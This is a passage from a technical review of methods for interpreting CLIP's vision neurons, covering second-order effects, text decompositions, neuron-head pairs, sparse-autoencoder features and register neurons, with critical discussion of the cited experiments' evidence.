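"Hotel" gets a weight of −0.75, although the inner product between its vector and the neuron's direction is zero. The neuron therefore does not change the score of "hotel". The negative weight only removes the hotel-related part of "ski resort". The direct way to test whether a neuron lowers a concept's score is to compute the inner product between the neuron's direction and that concept's text vector.

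Text vectors also have a lot in common with one another, which can produce further negative weights. In CLIP, as Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, explain, images and texts occupy two separate, cone-shaped regions of the joint space. If each text vector is a shared part $c$ plus an individual part $u_j$, then

$$\sum_j\gamma_j\,M_{\text{text}}(t_j)=\Big(\sum_j\gamma_j\Big)c+\sum_j\gamma_j\,u_j.$$

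A neuron direction describes how the output changes between images, so it may contain little of $c$. If so, the weights must add up to roughly zero, so some must be negative even if the neuron opposes nothing. Gentile and colleagues avoid this by subtracting the average image vector and the average text vector before the decomposition, and they allow only positive weights. Gandelsman and colleagues don't describe such a step. Of the 64 texts they list for the eight neurons, 15 have negative weights.

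The sign of a neuron's direction is arbitrary as well. The direction is a principal component, and if $r$ is one, so is $-r$. Reversing both the direction and the coefficient $x(I)$ leaves the approximated effect unchanged but flips every weight in the description. This may be why the two lists for #974 both place races and sea animals at opposite ends, but give races positive weights in one list and a negative weight in the other. A simple way to make the signs meaningful is to choose each direction's sign so that the coefficient is positive on the images where the neuron has its largest effects.

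### Four texts or 128

To measure how much of a neuron's effect the texts capture, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced every neuron direction in layer 9 with its text reconstruction $\hat r$, using 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 texts per neuron, and measured zero-shot accuracy on a tenth of the ImageNet validation set. Accuracy approached that of the intact model at 128 texts. Image descriptions gave higher accuracy than single words when there were few texts, but the difference vanished as the number of texts grew.

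The published lists give only four of the 128 texts in each neuron's decomposition, but the accuracy result depends on all 128. If all 128 texts had equal weights and perpendicular vectors, the top four would account for about 3% of the squared length of the reconstruction. If each of the top four instead had three times the weight of the others, they would account for about 23%. Publishing the weights, or the similarity between $r$ and a reconstruction from the top four texts alone, would show how much of the neuron those four texts describe.

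The result for 128 texts is also weaker than it seems. If the 30,000 text vectors pointed in random directions in the 512-dimensional space, the 128 texts closest to any given direction could, by a rough calculation, reconstruct about three quarters of its squared length, and matching pursuit would do better. Four texts could reconstruct only about 12%. Real text vectors cluster together, so the true figures for a random direction are probably lower. Still, a good reconstruction from 128 texts doesn't show that the neuron is made up of those 128 concepts. One could decompose random directions using the same pool and see how many more texts they need than neurons do. If four texts captured much more of a neuron direction than of a random one, that would be good evidence for the short lists.

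Errors from many neurons can cancel when the experiment replaces a whole layer, as with the one-direction approximation, so high accuracy doesn't guarantee that each description is good. For example, Bu and Gandelsman report that neuron #2384 in a convolutional version of CLIP has its largest effects on images of internet routers, but its top three words are "kobe" (+1.00), "alfa" (−0.98) and "redmond" (+0.91). By contrast, neuron #624, which responds to butterflies, gets "wings" (+1.73), "butterfly" (+1.69) and "kite" (+1.20). One direction captures less of a neuron's effect in that model than in ViT-B-32, which may be why the description of neuron #2384 fails.

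### How the pool limits the description

Matching pursuit can only use texts from the pool. If no text in the pool describes what a neuron writes toward, the algorithm approximates it with neighbouring texts, and a reader has to guess what those texts have in common.

Gentile and colleagues compared four pools of text that researchers use for CLIP. The smallest has 3,498 short image descriptions and comes from the earlier work on attention heads. The other three have about 15,000 frequent words and word pairs, 153,000 entries from the dictionary WordNet, and 1.35 million entries from ConceptNet, a multilingual database of concepts. ConceptNet gave the closest reconstructions for every number of texts and all three selection methods. The two smallest pools leave out sexual and violent terms, although CLIP represents such content, so a researcher using them to look for components that respond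 to violence couldn't find the right words.

A larger pool of texts makes a close fit easier, even for directions that have no clear meaning, so it isn't necessarily better for the reader. A fair comparison would therefore also include random directions.

The pool of image descriptions has an advantage in the accuracy test of Gandelsman and colleagues, because its texts describe the 1,000 ImageNet classes and the test measures how well CLIP tells those classes apart. ChatGPT was told to leave out the name of the class it was describing, but the pool still mentions Border Terriers and Bullmastiffs, two of the breeds in ImageNet. The higher accuracy with few texts may therefore come from a good match with the test set rather than from full sentences being better descriptions than words.

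### Describing a neuron by what activates it

Most methods for describing a neuron start from the images that activate it. CLIP-Dissect, an earlier method by Oikarinen and Weng, records a neuron's activation on many images and looks for the concept whose similarity to those images follows the same pattern. In *MICLIP*, Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026) call such methods input-centric and the second-order method output-centric.

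The two kinds of description can differ without either being wrong. Suppose a neuron fires on railway tracks and pushes CLIP's output toward "train". "Tracks" predicts when the neuron will be active, while "train" predicts which class it will make more likely. Explaining why CLIP classifies a photograph of empty tracks as a train requires both descriptions.

Gandelsman and colleagues compared the texts for the eight neurons in layer 9 with the images on which each neuron has its largest effects, and they report that the texts match the objects in the top ten images. The texts come from the direction in which the neuron writes, so the match suggests that these neurons usually write toward something that is in the image. But they judged the match by eye, and for only eight neurons. They also ranked the images by the size of the effect, not by activation, so images that activate a neuron strongly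 but get little attention from later heads don't appear.

Shi and colleagues tested whether a description based on inputs or one based on outputs is better for finding the components behind a class. They trained a linear map from a model's internal activations to CLIP's joint space. One version learned to match the input image, another learned to match the label that the model predicted, and the full method did both. For each ImageNet class, they then took the five units closest to the class name, doubled or zeroed their activations, and measured the change in accuracy:

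| Training signal | ResNet-50, doubled | ResNet-50, zeroed | CLIP, doubled | CLIP, zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input image | +3.71 | −12.63 | +0.31 (±1.02) | −4.09 (±2.51) |
| Predicted label | +5.71 | −17.98 | +0.44 (±0.41) | −1.17 (±0.03) |
| Both | +5.32 | −17.24 | +1.10 (±0.05) | −1.50 (±0.08) |

In ResNet-50, the version trained on labels found more influential units. In CLIP, zeroing the units from the image-trained version did more damage, though its results varied a lot between runs. On textures, which were not in the maps' training data, doubling the units from the label-trained version should have raised CLIP's accuracy but lowered it by 2.60 points (±2.50).

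This is only indirect evidence about second-order effects. The output-centric version learns from predicted labels and doesn't trace a route through the network. Its units in CLIP are also residual stream channels, not MLP neurons. The evidence does suggest that a description of what a unit writes isn't always more useful than a description of what activates it.

### A method that uses only the weights

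Gandelsman and colleagues fitted each neuron's direction to images, so the direction depends partly on which images they used. If a neuron mainly recognises X-rays, its effects on ImageNet photographs may all be small, and the direction fitted to them could describe something incidental. Gentile and colleagues' method, SITH, avoids this problem by working from the model's weights, but it describes attention heads rather than neurons.

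SITH applies singular value decomposition to a head's OV matrix, which splits it into pairs of directions:

$$W_{VO}=\sum_{i}\sigma_i\,v_i\,u_i^{\top}.$$

The head responds to the part of its input along $u_i$ and writes a proportional amount along $v_i$, with $\sigma_i$ setting the strength. Each head of the ViT-L-14 model in the study has 64 such pairs, which makes 4,096 across the last four layers. SITH projects each writing direction into the joint space and describes it with a variant of matching pursuit. For one direction in the last layer, the top texts are "pink red", "red telephone" and "red and white factors". For a direction three layers earlier, they include "two girls", "doublepack" and "comedy duos", which all involve pairs.

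When picking the next text, the variant adds a second term to the usual score. If $\rho$ is the remainder, $S$ is the set of texts picked so far and $t_j$ now stands for the vector of a candidate text, the score is

$$\langle\rho,\,t_j\rangle+\frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S}\langle t_j,\,t_i\rangle.$$

The second term favours texts similar to those already in the set, and $\lambda$ controls how strongly. Gentile and colleagues asked a language model to rate how well each set of texts fits together, and compared the ratings with reconstruction accuracy. Picking the most similar texts gave coherent sets but poor reconstructions, while ordinary matching pursuit with positive weights gave good reconstructions but less coherent sets. The new score gave a compromise between the two.

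This compromise can make a neuron look simpler than it is. If a neuron writes toward both terriers and tents, a method that prefers related texts might list five kinds of terrier and leave out tents. Neither coherence nor a language model's ratings can reveal this, so one should first run the decomposition with $\lambda=0$.

SITH also uses some data, because it corrects for the gap between images and texts with the average image vector from a collection of captioned photographs. The model's weights alone can't show how often a head uses a particular direction, because that depends on the head's input and attention weights. The same limit would apply to a neuron, since how much of its signal each head passes on depends on the image.

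Gentile and colleagues also tested their descriptions by using them to change the model. In the Waterbirds dataset, some birds appear against the wrong background, such as a land bird over water, and CLIP often misclassifies them. A language model read the descriptions of all 4,096 writing directions and marked those related to backgrounds or locations. Removing the marked directions raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images from 47.9% to 70.6%, while removing the same number of directions at random lowered it to 45.1%. The language model chose directions using only their descriptions, so if the descriptions had been mostly wrong, the two results should have been close. Removing whole heads, chosen with TextSpan, the text-based method from Gandelsman and colleagues' earlier study of heads, raised accuracy to 68.0%.

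### Testing descriptions with misleading images

Gandelsman and colleagues tested their neuron descriptions by using them to predict which unrelated objects would make CLIP misclassify an image. If a neuron writes toward both "deer" and some unrelated object, including that object in a picture of a dog should raise the score of "deer".

Each test involved two classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled images. Let $v$ be the text vector of the wrong class minus that of the true class. The researchers took the 100 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest inner product with $v$, positive or negative. They gave each word $j$ in the pool of 30,000 a score that adds up its weights in these neurons' descriptions:

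$$w_j=\sum_{n}\gamma_j^{n}\,\langle v,\,r_n\rangle.$$

For example, if a neuron's direction has an inner product of 0.2 with $v$ and the word has a weight of 1.5 in the neuron's description, the neuron adds 0.3 to the score. The direction's sign is arbitrary, but reversing it changes the sign of both factors and leaves their product the same.

Generative models then produced scenes that combined the true class with objects from the 25 highest-scoring words. Each pair of classes had three runs, and each run produced 100 images, ten from each of ten scene descriptions. The researchers removed by hand any image that contained the wrong class or lacked the true one. The table shows the number of images, out of 100, that CLIP assigned to the wrong class, with the standard deviation in brackets.

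| True class → wrong class | Second-order effect | Similar words | Ablation effect | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog → deer | 22.7 (±0.5) | 3.3 (±0.9) | 6.3 (±4.8) | 0.3 (±0.5) |
| Bird → frog | 8.0 (±4.5) | 5.0 (±2.9) | 1.0 (±1.4) | 0.3 (±0.5) |
| Ship → automobile | 7.0 (±4.5) | 1.3 (±0.9) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 1.3 (±1.9) |
| Ship → truck | 5.7 (±0.9) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 0.0 (±0.0) | 0.0 (±0.0) |
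| Horse → automobile | 5.3 (±1.9) | 1.0 (±1.4) | 2.8 (±3.7) | 1.0 (±1.4) |

The column for random neurons shows how often CLIP makes this mistake when a scene contains objects with no special connection to the wrong class. "Similar words" uses the words whose text vectors are closest to $v$, without using any neurons. The words in the "ablation effect" column come from decomposing each neuron's main direction under ablation. For every method, an automatic filter removed synonyms of the wrong class.

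Second-order descriptions did best for all five pairs. If they were no better than one of the other methods, they would still beat it on all five about 3% of the time by chance, assuming the pairs are independent. The differences are much larger than the spread between runs for dog to deer and ship to truck, but for horse to automobile and bird to frog, the spreads overlap with those of the next-best method. With only three runs, the standard deviations are also very uncertain. A mean of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 1.4, for example, could come from three runs with 0, 0 and 3 errors.

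Dog to deer also raises the average for the second-order descriptions, from 6.5 images over the other four pairs to 9.7 over all five. The averages for the ablation effect and the similar words are both about 2 over all five pairs.

With such low rates, the filtering by hand could affect the results. Images that contain a deer have to be removed, because CLIP isn't really wrong to answer "deer" if there is one behind the dog. But someone has to decide whether a vague shape in the background is a deer, and a few such decisions could change a count of five or six. Gandelsman and colleagues don't report how many images they removed, or whether the person who removed them knew which method had produced each image.

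A single direction explains a much smaller share of a neuron's ablation effect than of its second-order effect, so describing that direction leaves out much more of the ablation effect. The counts for ablation effects may be low only because one direction summarizes these effects poorly, not because they contain less information about the neuron.

The low success rates don't mean that the descriptions are mostly wrong. An image counts as a success only if the added objects outweigh a clearly visible dog or ship, and the generative models don't always draw everything in the prompt. An object could raise the score of "deer" in every image and still change the answer in only a few. Measuring the change in score would use all the images and give a more precise result.

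The test can't validate the description of a particular neuron, because it combines words from the descriptions of 100 neurons and a few good descriptions could produce all the errors. To test one neuron, a researcher could take an image that CLIP misclassifies, remove the second-order effect of the neuron whose description supplied the added object, and check whether the wrong class's score falls.

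Gandelsman and colleagues also used the descriptions to name what is in an image. For each word, they added up its weights across the neurons with large effects on the image, multiplying each weight by the size of that neuron's effect. The top ten words were related to the objects and places in their example images. In each example, the highest-scoring word came from the descriptions of only one or two neurons, so one wrong description could have put the wrong word at the top.

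### Testing directions with segmentation

Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to an object. CLIP isn't trained to do this, but a neuron's activations on the image patches form a rough map of where it fires. To segment a given class of object, Gandelsman and colleagues took the 200 neurons in layers 8 to 10 whose directions had the largest inner products, in absolute value, with the class name's embedding. They averaged these neurons' activation maps, rescaled the result to run from 0 to 1, and counted everything above 0.5 as part of the object.

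They compared this with earlier methods on ImageNet-Segmentation, where each image has one foreground object to separate from the background:

| Method | Pixel accuracy | Mean IoU | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention weights | 69.6 | 49.8 | 80.0 |
| Attention heads (TextSpan) | 76.5 | 58.1 | 84.1 |
| Neurons (second-order effect) | 78.1 | 59.0 | 84.9 |

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area the predicted and true regions share, divided by the area they cover together. It is stricter than pixel accuracy. If an object fills 40 of 100 pixels and a method marks 40 pixels, 30 of them correctly, the pixel accuracy is 80%, but the IoU is 60% for the object and 71% for the background.

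The neurons improve on the heads by 1.6 points of pixel accuracy and 0.9 points of mean IoU. These gains are small, and the comparison includes no measure of uncertainty. In example images, the heads highlighted the most distinctive parts of an object, while the neurons covered more of it.

This test doesn't use the words in a neuron's description, because the method compares the class name with the neuron direction itself. The result therefore supports the directions but not the lists of texts. It also connects what a neuron writes with where it fires. If neurons that write toward "dog" fired all over the image, their average map wouldn't outline the dog. However, the method could select neurons more precisely. It ignores the sign of the inner product, so it may include neurons that write away from the class, and these could fire on the background.

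Separating one object from its background is also easier than labelling many classes in the same image. For the harder task, Bu and Gandelsman named SC-CLIP the best training-free method in 2025. It changes how CLIP computes attention and doesn't use neuron directions.

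## Splitting a neuron's effect by attention head

Replacing each neuron's effect with a single direction preserves almost all of ViT-B-32's accuracy. In other models, the same replacement can lower accuracy, which is a sign that one direction doesn't approximate the effect well. One remedy is to describe the neuron's contribution through each attention head separately.

### How a change in attention turns the effect

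In the earlier example, a neuron has activations of 0 on the class token, 2 on patch 1 and 1 on patch 2. Head A sends its signal along $(1.0,\,0.2)$ and head B along $(-0.5,\,1.0)$. The weighted activations are 1.5 for head A and 0.6 for head B, so the total effect is $(1.2,\,0.9)$.

Suppose that on another image the neuron's activations are the same, but the heads attend to different tokens. Head A now gives weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 to the class token and the two patches, and head B gives them 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. The weighted activations become 0.3 and 1.2, and the total is

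$$0.3\,(1.0,\,0.2)+1.2\,(-0.5,\,1.0)=(-0.3,\,1.26).$$

The effect has turned by about 67 degrees, although the neuron fires exactly as before and neither head's direction has changed. If the neuron's average effect is close to zero, the best single direction for these two images captures 71% of the two effects' combined squared length. Projecting onto that direction replaces $(-0.3,\,1.26)$ with about $(0.46,\,0.83)$, so the neuron seems to raise the score of a class that depends positively on the first coordinate when it actually lowers it.

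The covariance matrix of the effect across images shows when this matters:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\phi)=V\,C\,V^{\top}.$$

The columns of $V$ are the fixed vectors along which the later heads send the neuron's signal, and $C$ is the covariance matrix of the weighted activations. One direction explains all the variance if the weighted activations always change in the same proportions, or if every head sends the signal in the same direction.

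### A model in which the sum is complete

Bu and Gandelsman split neurons' effects by head in the versions of CLIP whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network. They worked mainly with the RN50x16 model. Its last convolutional block ends with a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero, and outputs 3,072 channels at each position of a coarse grid. Each channel counts as a neuron. An attention layer then pools the grid into a single image vector. This layer treats the $K$ grid positions as tokens, adds a class token equal to their average, and adds a learned position vector to each token.

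Let $z_i^n$ be entry $n$ of token $i$, which is the neuron's activation there plus a constant for the position. The pooling layer returns only what its heads write to the class token. With $z_i$ as a row vector, and with the final projection included in each head's OV matrix, the image representation is

$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_h\sum_i a_i^h(I)\,z_i\,W_{VO}^h .$$

Each row of $W_{VO}^h$ belongs to one neuron. Writing $v^{n,h}$ for row $n$, we can expand the product as $z_iW_{VO}^h=\sum_n z_i^n\,v^{n,h}$ and regroup:

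$$M_{\text{image}}(I)=\sum_n\sum_h r^{n,h}(I),\qquad r^{n,h}(I)=\Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\,z_i^n\Big)\,v^{n,h}.$$

The vector $r^{n,h}$ is the contribution of one neuron-head pair. As in a vision transformer, it is a weighted activation times a fixed vector. (The published formula has the whole token vector $z_i$ where it needs the single entry $z_i^n$.)

Apart from constant bias terms, these contributions add up to the model's entire output, because nothing bypasses the pooling layer and no head or MLP follows it. In a vision transformer, the same sum leaves out the direct path from neurons to the output, as well as paths through several heads in sequence or through later MLPs.

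The sum is complete only if the attention weights are held fixed, because the neurons also help set those weights. It also covers only the last step of the computation, showing how a last-layer neuron affects the output but not how the network computed that neuron's activation. Bu and Gandelsman can't divide the output among earlier layers in the same way because a ResNet applies a ReLU after each addition to the residual stream.

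### How many directions a ResNet neuron needs

To compare neurons with neuron-head pairs, Bu and Gandelsman collected their contributions on 1,000 ImageNet test images and computed principal components from the 50 largest contributions of each neuron or pair. They then rebuilt the output from these components and measured zero-shot accuracy on the ImageNet validation set, first in RN50x16 and then in the larger RN50x64.

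| Reconstruction | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Pairs, one direction each | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| Neurons, one direction each | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Neurons, two directions | 69.0% | 72.8% |
| Neurons, three directions | 69.7% | 73.3% |
| Neurons, four directions | 70.0% | not reported |

The perfect result for pairs follows from the formula, since a pair's contribution always lies along $v^{n,h}$. It confirms that the calculation is right, but doesn't show whether a pair stands for one concept.

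RN50x16 has 48 heads in its pooling layer, so a neuron's contributions could vary in up to 48 directions. The rows for neurons show that four directions are enough to bring accuracy within 0.7 points of the intact model, so most of the variation that matters for classification lies in a few directions.

In ViT-B-32, Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the second-order effects of one layer at a time and left the rest of the output exact. In the ResNet, the replacement covers the whole output, so equally large errors in each neuron could reduce accuracy more. A larger drop in the ResNet therefore doesn't show that its neurons are more complicated than those of ViT-B-32. Comparing the share of variance that one direction explains in each model would be a fairer test.

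### Which pairs matter

RN50x16 keeps most of its accuracy with only a small fixed set of its roughly 147,000 neuron-head pairs. Bu and Gandelsman ranked the pairs by the size of their largest contributions, kept the same top 20% for every image and replaced the others with their averages. Accuracy fell by only about 5%. The earlier experiment on ViT-B-32 kept different neurons for different images, so it didn't show whether some neurons could be left out altogether.

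Keeping the top 10% of neuron-head pairs gave accuracy nearly 38 points higher than keeping the top 10% of neurons. Both choices keep about 14,700 pairs, but keeping a neuron means keeping all 48 of its pairs. The best set of pairs can't do worse than the best set of neurons, since any set of neurons is also a set of pairs, but the size of the gap suggests that many neurons matter, each mainly through a few heads.

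### Butterflies and butterfly clothing

Bu and Gandelsman also looked at the images on which particular pairs contribute most. For the butterfly neuron mentioned earlier, #624, the contribution through head 21 is largest on a narrower group of images, which show clothing with butterflies on it. They chose this pair because its direction was the most similar to the text "butterfly", and took two more from a random selection of four. Matching pursuit gave the following words, with a minus sign after those with negative weights:

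| Neuron and its top images | Words for the neuron | Words for the pair |
|---|---|---|
| #624, butterflies | wings, butterfly, kite | Head 21: butterfly, roses (−), grizzlies |
| #2384, internet routers | kobe, alfa (−), redmond | Head 35: routers, tutorials (−), spur (−) |
| #1300, people | smileys, masterpieces, affiliated | Head 46: cnn, cto (−), varsity (−) |

Splitting the neuron clearly helps with the routers, since the word "routers" appears only in the pair's description. For people, neither list is easy to understand. The butterfly pair's description includes the right general word, but nothing in it refers to clothing. The pair's direction is also much more similar to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing".

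The formula suggests why, since the words describe the fixed vector, while the ranking of images depends only on the size of the weighted activation. Head 21 may attend to butterflies mainly when they are on clothing, but write only "butterfly" to the output. The pair would then be active mainly for butterfly clothing, but no text decomposition of the fixed vector would find the clothing, because that vector describes only the pair's effect on the output.

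To look for more such cases, Bu and Gandelsman picked six neurons at random from 30 whose directions closely matched some word. They asked ChatGPT to compare each neuron-head pair's top images with the neuron's own and say whether the pair covered a narrower concept. After checking about five of the 48 heads per neuron by hand, they found several narrower concepts for all six. They didn't run a control, such as asking ChatGPT about random selections from the neuron's own top images, so some of these concepts may be accidental.

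Pairs are still polysemantic, and even the butterfly-clothing pair has an unrelated image among its top images. To measure this more generally, Bu and Gandelsman computed how tightly the top ten images for each neuron and each pair cluster in CLIP's joint space. Far more pairs than neurons had tight clusters, but there are 48 times as many pairs, so the share of each with tight clusters would be a better measure.

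The size of the heads is another reason not to expect one concept per pair. Each head in this model works with 64 numbers, so the fixed vectors of its 3,072 pairs lie in a space of at most 64 dimensions, and many must overlap. The directions that Gentile and colleagues use describe a head more compactly, but they don't show which neuron supplied the signal.

### Using pairs for segmentation and dataset monitoring

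Bu and Gandelsman used pairs to segment images from PASCAL Context, a dataset in which one image can contain many labelled classes. For each class name, they took the $k$ pairs with the most similar directions. Each pair supplies two maps of the image. One is the neuron's activation at each position, $Z^n$. The other, $L^h$, is the similarity between the class name and what the head contributes from each position. They multiplied the two maps position by position and added up the products:

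$$\hat L(I)=\sum_{r=1}^{k}Z^{n_r}(I)\circ L^{h_r}(I).$$

In one image of a dog and a cat, the neurons' map for "dog" also highlighted the cat, and the heads' map had its own errors. Multiplying the two maps keeps only the areas where both are high.

| Method | Image encoder | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron maps only | RN50x16 | 16.5 |
| MaskCLIP | RN50x16 | 22.8 |
| Head maps only | RN50x16 | 24.7 |
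| Neuron maps times head maps | RN50x16 | 26.2 |
| SC-CLIP | ViT-B/16 | 40.1 |

The combined maps beat MaskCLIP, an earlier method that needs no extra training, by 3.4 points. Most of this gain comes from the head maps, and the neurons add only 1.5 points. SC-CLIP scores far higher, though its image encoder also has a finer grid, with one position every 16 pixels in each direction instead of every 32.

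The best result used 20,000 pairs per class, about 14% of all pairs. With the 100 most similar pairs, mean IoU was only 20.0. If a few pairs represented each class, adding thousands of less similar ones should have made the segmentation worse. The method probably benefits from averaging many noisy maps, so the score is weak evidence for the meaning of individual pairs.

The second application used only five pairs per concept. The Stanford Cars dataset contains photographs of cars from different years, and the share of yellow cars or convertibles varies by year. For each concept, Bu and Gandelsman divided the size of the five pairs' contributions by the size of the whole output and compared the result with the true labels. The average correlation across years was 0.85 for "yellow" and 0.71 for "convertible". One ordinary run per image gives the contributions for every concept, which makes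 the method practical for large datasets. But they tested only these two concepts numerically, and they didn't compare the pairs with a simpler measure, the similarity between CLIP's final image vector and the word "yellow".

### Learned features as the unit

Neurons and heads are parts of the network, and training doesn't require either to match a concept. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network that learns new units, called features, from a model's internal activations. A common version turns an activation vector $x$ into a long list $z$ and back:

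$$z=\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x-b)\big),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b.$$

TopK keeps the few largest entries of $z$ and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature, so the autoencoder rebuilds $x$ from a few directions in a large dictionary. Training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and $\hat x$. If a neuron responds to both cars and boats, the dictionary can hold a separate feature for each.

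*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies this method to the residual stream at every layer of three vision transformers, including a CLIP model. The researchers showed 16 non-experts randomly chosen features and neurons without saying which were which. At every layer, the participants rated the features as easier to interpret than the neurons. The researchers also labelled 6,600 features by hand and found that they progress from colours and lines in early layers to objects in later ones.

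The method traces a prediction by linking features in neighbouring layers. It uses gradients to estimate how strongly a feature $u$ affects the output through a later feature $d$, then keeps the features with the strongest links. For one image of a Granny Smith apple, the main features were green colour in layers 0 to 5, round shape in layer 6, round fruit in layer 8 and a feature specific to Granny Smiths in layer 9.

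One can test such a circuit by keeping only its units and setting the rest to typical values. Let $m$ be the score of the target class. The circuit's faithfulness is

$$\frac{m(\text{circuit})-m(\text{no units})}{m(\text{full model})-m(\text{no units})}.$$

Averaged over circuits of different sizes, faithfulness in CLIP was 82.3% for features and 32.4% for neurons, compared with 27.0% and 25.0% for random choices. In a vision transformer trained on labelled images, it was 94.1% for features and 61.4% for neurons.

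These figures favour features, but they aren't enough to decide between features and the neurons discussed here. The neurons in the comparison appear to be residual stream channels, not MLP neurons with their own output vectors. A feature circuit can also include an error term for whatever the autoencoder failed to reconstruct. The method averages over tokens and accounts for attention only indirectly, through gradients, so it doesn't show which head carried a signal.

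Features can be tied to heads by learning them separately for each head, but they then reconstruct the layer's output less accurately. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, learned a separate set of features for each late attention head in CLIP. They also trained a dictionary of the same size on all of a layer's heads together. The mixed dictionary's reconstruction error was 17 to 23% lower. However, the head that contributed most to a mixed feature supplied only 10 to 14% of it, compared with the 6 to 8% expected by chance, so one can't reliably assign mixed features to heads afterwards.

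CLIP can call a cat a goose if the image includes a note with the word "goose", so Liu and colleagues used the separate features to find heads that read text in images. When they stopped those heads from attending to image patches, average accuracy on photographs of objects with misleading notes rose from 45.6% to 82.4% across five CLIP models. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.0 point. They also ranked heads from gradients, without any learned features. This ranking matched the heads' measured effects nearly as well as the feature-based one in the smaller of two models (a correlation of 0.65, compared with 0.71) and equally well in the larger. Unlike the feature-based ranking, it required images with text added to them.

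### What each unit costs

| Unit | Number | Training | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron with one direction | 3,072 per layer of ViT-B-32, and 3,072 in RN50x16's last layer | None | Negligible accuracy loss in ViT-B-32, 3.8 points in RN50x16 |
| Neuron-head pair | 73,728 for layer 9 of ViT-B-32, and about 147,000 in RN50x16 | None | Exact for the routes it covers, given the attention weights |
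| Learned feature | 2 to over 100 times the length of the activation vector | 12 to 14 hours on one GPU per autoencoder in the residual replacement study | Up to 15% of the variance unexplained at each layer in that study |

Splitting every neuron by head produces too many neuron-head pairs for a person to read and label by hand. *Extraction and Analysis of Multimodal Concepts in Vision Language Models* (2026) points out the same problem for dictionaries, which can have more than 100,000 features. Splitting only the neurons whose first principal component explains little of their effect would keep the number of pairs much lower.

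Small reconstruction errors can also accumulate when features replace a model's own components in every layer. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that a vision transformer's MLP blocks can be replaced accurately in some settings. But *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that replacing all the MLP outputs in an 18-layer language model preserved the top prediction on only about half of the prompts.

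The second-order formula applies to any unit that adds a fixed vector, scaled by a number, to the residual stream, so it can also trace learned features through attention heads. A feature learned from an MLP block's output is such a unit. Its direction $d$ can replace the neuron's output vector, and each later head sends it along $P\,W_{VO}^{l',h}\,d$. Attribution graphs for language models trace features in a similar way. For features learned from the residual stream itself, adding up the effects over layers would count the same signal several times. A signal written in layer 5, for example, is still in the stream at layers 6 and 7, where other autoencoders can detect it again.

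## What the calculation leaves out and how to check for it

A neuron with a small second-order effect may still be important, because it can also influence the output by changing where later heads attend, by rescaling what other components have written, or by acting on later neurons and chains of heads. Researchers have found neurons that work in several of these ways, though mostly in models other than ViT-B-32.

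### Queries and keys

The class token's query in a head is $q=W_Q z_0$, and token $i$'s key is $k_i=W_K z_i$. The head scores each token by the inner product of query and key, divided by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of these vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights. If we ignore normalisation, a neuron that adds $p_i w$ to patch $i$ changes that patch's score by

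$$\frac{p_i\;q^{\top}W_K\,w}{\sqrt d}.$$

On the class token, the neuron changes the query instead, which changes the attention scores of all tokens. Gandelsman and colleagues left both effects for future work.

Suppose a head gives two patches equal attention scores, so each has a weight of 0.5. Attending only to the first patch would add 1.0 to the score of "boat", and attending only to the second would add nothing. If a neuron raises the first patch's attention score by 2, the weights become 0.88 and 0.12, and the head's contribution to "boat" rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The contribution rises by the same amount even if the head's OV matrix maps the neuron's own vector to zero, which means the neuron has no second-order effect through this head.

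In the clearest known case in vision transformers, the vectors of a few patches become extremely long partway through the network. These patches usually lie on plain background, but the class token attends to them strongly. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) showed that models trained with a few extra tokens, called registers, keep the long vectors in those tokens instead of on the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid et al., 2025) traced the long vectors to a small set of "register neurons". In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, an openly trained version of CLIP, the long vectors appear after the MLP of layer 6. Fewer than ten neurons in that layer consistently had large activations on the patch with the longest vector, averaged over 1,000 images.

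To test whether such neurons cause the long vectors, Jiang and colleagues picked the ten neurons in the preceding layers with the highest average activations on these patches. They copied each neuron's highest activation to a randomly chosen patch and set its activation to zero everywhere else. The long vector moved to the chosen patch, and so did the class token's attention. The same edit to random neurons had little effect, even when they were given the register neurons' high activations. The effect therefore depends on the direction in which register neurons write as well as on how strongly they fire.

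Setting the register neurons' activations to zero lowered zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%. Moving the activations to an extra, empty token left accuracy unchanged at 71.3%. The model evidently needs some token to hold the long vector, but it doesn't matter which. A list of words would describe these neurons poorly, because their function has little to do with what the image shows.

The second-order effect may miss register neurons almost entirely. Jiang and colleagues cite a suggestion that OpenCLIP's value projection, the first step of a head's value path, maps the long vectors to nearly zero. If so, the fixed vector $v=P\,W_{VO}\,w$ is also close to zero for the neurons that write them. The indirect evidence for this is that maps of the image computed from the value projection contain much less background noise than one would expect if the long vectors passed through it.

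Bu and Gandelsman found fewer than 18 register neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP. This model has no unusually long token vectors, but its class token always attends heavily to the last image token. They zeroed each neuron's activation in turn on 1,000 images and ranked the neurons by how much this changed the attention to that token. Splitting the output into neuron-head pairs can't reveal these neurons, because it holds the attention weights fixed. Intervening on the register neurons improved segmentation by only 0.36% with 100 pairs per class, and with many more pairs it either had no effect or made segmentation worse.

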